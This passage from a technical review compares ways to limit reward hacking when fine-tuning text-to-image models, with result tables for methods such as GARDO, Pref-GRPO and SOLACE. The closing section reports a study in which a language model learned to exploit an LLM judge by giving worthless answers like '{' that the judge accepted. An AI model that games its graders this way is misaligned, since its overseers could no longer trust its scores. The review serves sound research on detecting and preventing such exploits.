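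The last component is a diversity bonus. The image encoder DINOv3 turns each picture into a vector, and the program measures the distance from each picture to the most similar one in its group. It multiplies positive advantages by this distance and leaves negative ones unchanged, so a bad picture can't gain by being unusual. Distances between pictures generated from the same prompt are usually well below 1, so the bonus mostly reduces the advantages of near-copies.

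The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after 2,000 training steps on the GenEval reward. HPSv3 is a newer version of the HPS preference score, and diversity is the average distance between pictures generated from the same prompt.

| Training | GenEval | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
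| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| *GARDO* without the diversity bonus | 0.95 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
| *GARDO* | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

*GARDO* matched the unpenalized run's reward and avoided most of its damage. The diversity bonus also improved every quality score. HPSv3 is the fairest of these scores because *GARDO* used the other two to help decide which pictures to penalize. The model's HPSv3 score still ended slightly below where it started. The ordinary penalty gave better quality scores but had not reached the same GenEval score. *GARDO*'s main advantage is speed, since Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 with an ordinary penalty by training longer.

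Unlike an ordinary penalty, *GARDO* uses some information about whether a gain is real, but that information comes entirely from the two extra scores. Those scores can detect that a picture has become ugly, but they are less likely to detect a structural flaw, since both often gave the flawed picture a higher score in the pairs Hong and colleagues collected.

### Giving small differences less weight

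Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, it can turn noise in the checker into large advantages. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with CLIPScore. A group with scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 gets exactly the same advantages as one with 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369, although the differences in the second group may be meaningless.

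Removing the division fixes this example, but *GARDO* tried it on the GenEval reward and found only a small benefit, with HPSv3 rising from 6.73 to 6.91. Sun and colleagues go further and raise each difference to a power:

A = sign(r − mean) · |r − mean|^(1 + γ)

With γ = 1, for example, the best picture in the first group gets an advantage 100 times as large as that of the best picture in the second, compared with 10 times without the power. The method then divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch to keep the overall scale stable.

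Two models were trained on a mixture of CLIP and HPS-v2.1 rewards, with DanceGRPO as the baseline. UniGenBench++ is a broad benchmark of how well images follow prompts.

| Model and benchmark | Original | DanceGRPO | Super-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, GenEval | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| FLUX.1-dev, UniGenBench++, short prompts | 61.1 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
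| FLUX.1-dev, UniGenBench++, long prompts | 69.2 | 65.7 | 68.3 |

On FLUX.1-dev, the method mostly prevented harm. The trained model's GenEval score ended one point above the original model's, but its counting score still fell from 0.74 to 0.64. The comparison changes both the power and the normalization, so it doesn't show how much the power contributes.

The method assumes that large differences in reward are more trustworthy than small ones. That is reasonable for CLIPScore, where errors are often small, but a question-based or detector reward can be wrong by a large amount. If the checker accepts one of 24 pictures because of a written number, that picture's reward is far higher than the rest, and the power preserves its large advantage while shrinking the others. The power would also weaken the signal from relations in a reward that averages over many elements. If a misplaced dog lowers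 the reward by a tenth and a missing cat lowers it by half, squaring the differences would widen the gap from a factor of 5 to a factor of 25.

### Smoothing the reward's gradient

Methods that backpropagate through the checker can find tiny changes in an image that raise its score without improving it, much as an adversarial attack fools an image classifier. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, reduce this problem without retraining the checker. They replace the reward of an image x with the lowest reward of any image within a small distance d of it, which they approximate as

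r_flat(x) ≈ r( x − d · ∇r(x) / ‖∇r(x)‖ )

The program moves the image a short way in the direction that lowers the score fastest, then uses the checker's gradient at that point. This removes most of the advantage of an image whose high score depends on a fragile pattern of pixels. The method also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward before computing the update.

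Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and measured how much a small change to the image could lower the reward. The larger the drop, the lower the images scored on PickScore (correlation −0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67), which is evidence that fragile scores are a warning sign. However, the measurements come from different points in training, so both trends could partly reflect how long the model had trained.

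The benefit was largest for weaker training methods. The results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS benchmark prompts, with HPSv2 as the reward.

| Training method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.07 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.13 |
| DRaFT-LV, smoothed | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.19 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.03 |
| AlignProp, smoothed | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.53 |

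Ordinary AlignProp raised the training reward but lowered PickScore, a mild case of reward hacking. With smoothing, both rose, and the training reward rose more than it did without smoothing, so the method seems to improve the optimization as well as restrain it. For ReFL, a stronger method, smoothing raised PickScore only from 21.96 to 22.13. In comparisons on two larger models, 17 people preferred the smoothed versions 57% to 65% of the time for appearance and 57% to 68% for match with the prompt. Kim and Sim describe this preference study as too small to be conclusive.

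None of these scores measures composition directly, and a detector's count has no useful gradient to smooth. Even with a vision-language model as the checker, smoothing removes only errors that a small change to the pixels would undo. A number written above eight turtles would still be legible after such a change, so the checker would still accept the picture.

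## Correcting the reward itself

Limits on the optimizer do not fix the checker's mistakes and omissions. A more direct remedy is to change what the reward measures or how it combines measurements. Swapping one general preference score for another may not be enough. *DiT-Reward* (2026) built such a score on a diffusion model and used it to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with Flow-GRPO. Training with either this score or HPSv3 led to reward hacking at a similar stage, with rigid, front-facing faces and images that matched the prompt less closely.

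### Penalizing visible flaws

Hong, Kao and colleagues, who found that common rewards mostly ignore bent rackets and extra limbs, built a reward to fill that gap. ArtifactReward asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and scores the picture by the probability of "no":

reward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Most of the work went into wording the question. Hong and colleagues labelled about 200 generated pictures as flawed or clean and began with "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" A program asks the model this question about each picture and collects the wrong answers. A language model reviews a sample of these mistakes and rewrites the instruction. The program then scores each new version by the log-probability the model assigns to the correct labels, keeps the best few and repeats. One resulting instruction is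 to look for irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, but to disregard deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements. The model's weights never change, which helps explain why so few labels are enough.

ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs of clean and flawed pictures and lower in 39, with two ties. Counting a tie as half, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best existing score. The tuning pictures and the test pairs seem to come from the same small collection, so accuracy on new pictures may be lower.

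The team then added ArtifactReward to each of its earlier rewards and retrained the autoregressive Janus-Pro models. GPT-4o rated the realism of their images on the WISE benchmark. Before any reward training, the small model had scored 0.355 and the large one 0.547.

| Main reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
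| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |

With ArtifactReward, both models became more realistic than before training under all three rewards. The small model's aesthetic rating rose under the detector but fell from 0.612 to 0.547 under HPS, probably because its colours became less saturated.

A generator could learn to game ArtifactReward too. The 80% comes from pictures that hadn't been optimized against it, and training would favour whichever flaws it misses. Because ArtifactReward is instructed to disregard surreal elements, a person with a bear's head might pass as intentional. Emptier pictures also contain fewer things that can look wrong, so this reward might add to the pressure towards plain backgrounds. GPT-4o's ratings suggest that gaming didn't outweigh the benefit in these runs, but it could in a longer run.

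### When one score pays for another

When a second reward is averaged with the first, the result can favor an attractive picture that contradicts the caption. Suppose one score measures the match with the caption and another measures appearance, both from 0 to 1. A plain picture of the brown dog to the right of the white cat scores 1.0 for match and 0.5 for appearance, an average of 0.75. A more attractive picture with the dog on the wrong side scores 0.8 and 0.75, an average of 0.775, so training pushes the model toward it. Doubling the weight on match reverses the order, unless the wrong picture's appearance score rises above 0.9. Any fixed set of weights determines how much better a picture must look to make up for an error.

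*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses dominance instead of setting an exchange rate. One picture dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. Neither of the two dog-and-cat pictures above dominates the other, but both dominate a picture that scores 0.8 for match and 0.5 for appearance. The pictures that no other picture dominates form the Pareto frontier.

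Before training, the original model generates 50 pictures for each prompt, and the program finds their frontier. During training, the program takes new pictures that the frontier dominates and pairs their scores with frontier points to minimize the total squared distance between them. This pairing is the optimal transport in the title. The minimized distance is the loss, and backpropagation through the reward models moves each picture's scores towards points where no reward is lower.

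Each prompt has its own frontier because the highest score a good picture can reach differs between prompts. The paper attributes reward hacking partly to the usual loss, C − Σ wₖRₖ, which uses the same target C for every prompt. But C is a constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient. The more important difference is probably that the usual loss always pushes the scores up, while the distance to a frontier falls to zero when a picture reaches it. The frontier is still affected by checker errors, because choosing the highest-scoring of 50 pictures also selects pictures that the checkers overrate.

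The method started with four rewards: CLIP, HPS, the preference score HP, and ICT, which the same group designed not to penalize extra detail. GPT-4o periodically checks the pictures for early signs of collapse. If it finds any, the program drops the responsible reward and returns to an earlier version of the model. Only ICT and HP remained, the two that best predict human choices. The program then also uses better pictures generated by the model being trained as targets, so the targets can improve during training.

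In tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, 17.1% of the new model's pictures beat the original model's on all four rewards. The best alternative, training on HP alone, reached 13.7%, and the weighted averages reached 12.4% to 13.4%. On CLIP, the new model's pictures scored lower than the original's more often than higher. Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred the new model's pictures to the original's 76% of the time, to those of one weighted average 80%, and to those of HP alone 61%.

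Part of the advantage over the weighted averages may come from dropping CLIP and HPS, which all the averages kept. The transport loss as Ba and colleagues use it requires differentiable rewards, so it can't use a detector's count. But dominance can be computed from scores alone, so a policy-gradient method could use it with a scene-graph reward.

### Checklists with vetoes

Even a single preference score lets an image's attractiveness make up for its errors, because it combines both in one number. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference score they built from about five million human votes. As the reward kept rising, the images stayed attractive but matched their prompts less and less.

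They therefore added a checklist. Gemini 3 Pro turned 10,000 prompts from real users into 182,230 yes-or-no questions, about 18 per prompt, with dependencies like those in a Davidsonian Scene Graph. Qwen3.6-27B answers them, and a question counts as "no" if any question it depends on does. The reward is the share of "yes" answers.

A second checklist covers what the picture should leave out, such as unrequested objects and scenery. It applies only to the roughly 31% of prompts that a classifier labels strict, such as one for a spaceship with no background. This restriction is a practical way to address a problem with precision in scene-graph matching, where penalizing extra elements also penalizes ordinary scenery. When Ban and colleagues applied the second checklist to every prompt, the background of one sample picture turned flat white.

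After a first round of training, they examined 205 cases in which the trained model had done worse than the original. Two faults kept recurring, and each got its own detector:

- Garbled text that the prompt hadn't requested. The checker can judge this from a single picture.
- Photorealism where the prompt had asked for another style, such as a storybook illustration. It is hard to say from one picture how much realism is too much, so the checker sees the original model's picture for the same prompt as well and decides which is more photorealistic. It does this in both orders, in case the order affects its answer.

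The comparison with the original model works rather like a KL penalty that applies to only one visible property.

A detector never adds to the reward. If z is a picture's preference score relative to the batch average, and v is 1 when a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise, the program uses

z − v · max(z, 0)

If a picture has garbled text, a preference score of 1.5 is cut to 0, but a score of −0.5 stays the same. A clean picture gets no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward by learning to satisfy the detector. When the team instead added the detectors' verdicts to the reward, the trained model's win rate against the original fell from 63.5% to 52.6%.

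The table shows win rates against the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts, according to two judges. From the third row on, each reward adds to the one in the row above it.

| Training reward | Judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash | Judged by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First checklist alone | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference score alone | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| With the second checklist, strict prompts only | 64.2% | 56.1% |
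| With the two detectors | 63.5% | 56.7% |

The first row is the most relevant to scene-graph rewards. Using only a detailed checklist with a strong checker as the reward produced a model that usually lost to the one it started from. Its pictures had less detail and sometimes lacked the requested style and scenery. Adding the preference score made up for this, but the model could still game the checklist. In one prompt, children's toys were supposed to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The model also put a solid wooden horse on the table, presumably because that made the toys easier for the checker to recognize.

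The detectors changed which comparisons the model won but didn't raise its overall win rate. It won more often on clean text and match with the prompt, and less often on composition and style. The model trained with the detectors lost clearly to the original on 234 prompts and the one trained without them on 204, but only 92 prompts were common to both. Averaging the two models' weight changes gave a third model, which needed no further training and won 66.0% of comparisons according to Gemini and 57.2% according to GPT-5.4. These results come from single training runs, and Gemini's verdicts on the same prompts were also used to choose which checkpoint to report, so the Gemini win rates are probably a little high.

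People preferred the model trained with the whole recipe to the original. On the public leaderboard Arena, where users choose between pictures without knowing which models made them, the averaged model scored 1,202 and the original FLUX.2-dev scored 1,133. A 69-point lead corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The model trained without the detectors scored 1,190, too close to the averaged model to show whether the detectors helped. For a second generator, Ideogram-4, the team saw no clear pattern of hacking after the first round and added no detectors. That model gained about 20 points.

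The main limit of this approach is that someone has to notice a fault before they can build a detector for it. Neither detector would catch an extra limb, for example.

### Comparing pictures in pairs

GRPO can turn small differences in reward into the same advantages as large ones. The four dog-and-cat pictures in the earlier example had rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. A group with rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.54 has a mean of 0.515 and a standard deviation of 0.015, so its advantages are the same: −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The best picture in the first group is the only one with a cat, but the best in the second may owe its lead to noise in the checker or a slight bias. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this an illusory advantage and argues that it causes reward hacking. In the paper's experiments, training on UnifiedReward's scores made pictures unnaturally dark,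 and training on HPS made them oversaturated.

Pref-GRPO stops scoring pictures one at a time. A vision-language model compares every pair in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins:

wᵢ = (number of pictures that i beats) / (G − 1)

GRPO then turns these win rates into advantages in the usual way. If four pictures have a clear order, their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

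These advantages would be the same whether the pictures differed greatly or hardly at all, so pairwise comparison doesn't remove the amplification that the paper describes. The super-linear method of Sun, Wang and colleagues, by contrast, gives large differences more weight. The benefit of pairwise comparison has to come from more reliable rankings. That is plausible for similar pictures, since it is often easier to pick the better of two than to score each consistently. But if the comparing model always prefers the darker picture, the darkest one wins every comparison and gets the largest advantage.

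The team trained FLUX.1-dev with each type of reward on 5,000 prompts. The paper's own benchmark, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the pictures.

| Training reward | UniGenBench, overall | UniGenBench, relations | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 67.3 | 62.9 | 6.13 |
| HPS | 58.8 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 6.20 |
| HPS and CLIP | 61.8 | 68.1 | 64.9 | 6.25 |
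| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 70.4 | 67.3 | 6.31 |
| Pairwise win rate | 69.5 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 6.52 |

Pairwise training did best on both composition and appearance. Some of the improvement may come from a stronger checker, because UnifiedReward-Think, which compared the pairs, reasons in writing before it answers, while the UnifiedReward baseline gave scores directly. The method also needs many more calls to the checker, because a group of 24 pictures contains 276 pairs.

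For scene-graph rewards, pairwise comparison could be most useful as a tiebreaker. When every picture in a group has all the requested elements, the graph reward gives no signal, and a comparison of whole pictures could favour the one with a four-legged dog and a proper background.

### The generator's own confidence

Kim and Cho's *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* introduced SOLACE, a reward with no external checker for the generator to exploit. SOLACE adds noise to a finished picture and gives a higher reward the smaller the generator's error in recovering that noise. The same kind of error served earlier as an estimate of a picture's likelihood, so SOLACE roughly rewards pictures that are already likely under the model, given the caption.

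SOLACE raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.71. It improved the score more when used to repair a model trained on PickScore. That model's GenEval score had dropped to 0.54, and further training with SOLACE raised it to 0.77, while its PickScore fell from 23.50 to 22.73. On a model trained with the GenEval reward, SOLACE lowered the GenEval score from 0.95 to 0.92 but raised text accuracy from 0.65 to 0.71.

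SOLACE's reward can also be hacked, because noise is easy to recover from a blank picture. When Kim and Cho trained on all the denoising steps, the model collapsed into blank or textureless images. Training on only the last 60% of the steps prevented this. The self-confidence reward also can't detect mistakes that the model makes confidently, so training on it is unlikely to correct a relation that the model usually gets wrong.

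### Testing a reward before training

Ban and colleagues found their two faults only after a full training run. A test before training could make that run unnecessary, but it would have to predict which of a checker's many mistakes the generator will learn to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin made such predictions for language models in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026). They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, like a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:".

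GRPO can reinforce a worthless answer only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. The study multiplies the two rates to get what it calls exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × how often the starting model gives this answer × how often the judge accepts it

The small model rarely gave such answers on its own, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to give 14 kinds of them at controlled rates. In 12 of the 36 main training runs, the model later exploited at least one kind. In all 12, the kind it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. That kind was also the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the model gave most often in only 2.

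A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well it resisted exploitation. One judge was right on 97.9% of ordinary answers but accepted "{" on 63% of problems. A second was right on 93.3% and accepted "{" on 13%. On hard problems, the model exploited the first judge in all three runs and the second in one of three. It never exploited a judge on easy problems, where honest answers often succeed and an accepted trick earns a much smaller advantage.

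In four further runs, a rule blocked one kind of worthless answer, and the model always found another. Predictions made beforehand were right about which kind it would find in three of the four runs. Blocking the model's first exploit delayed the next one by only 10 or 20 steps out of 300. Detectors for known faults in pictures may have the same weakness.

To apply the test to images, researchers would generate a few thousand pictures with the starting model, sort the incorrect ones by type of error, and measure how often the checker accepts each type. Suppose that, on prompts about numbers of animals, 1% of the pictures contain a written number and the checker accepts 60% of them. Another 10% show two animals merged into one, and the checker accepts 2% of them. In a training round of 1,152 pictures, the checker would accept about seven with written numbers and two with merged animals. Written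 numbers would probably become a problem first, even though merged animals are ten times as common.

The exact thresholds wouldn't carry over, since they come from one small language model trained without a KL penalty. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the model later switched to another kind of answer that the judge accepted more often.

The larger difficulty is that errors in pictures are harder to sort than strings like "{", and some of the worst damage occurs without a false acceptance. For example, a checker is right to accept a correctly placed dog and cat on a blank background. A better test for such cases would compare the rewards for the starting model's correct pictures with plain backgrounds and those with busy ones. If the plain ones score higher, training will probably remove the scenery.
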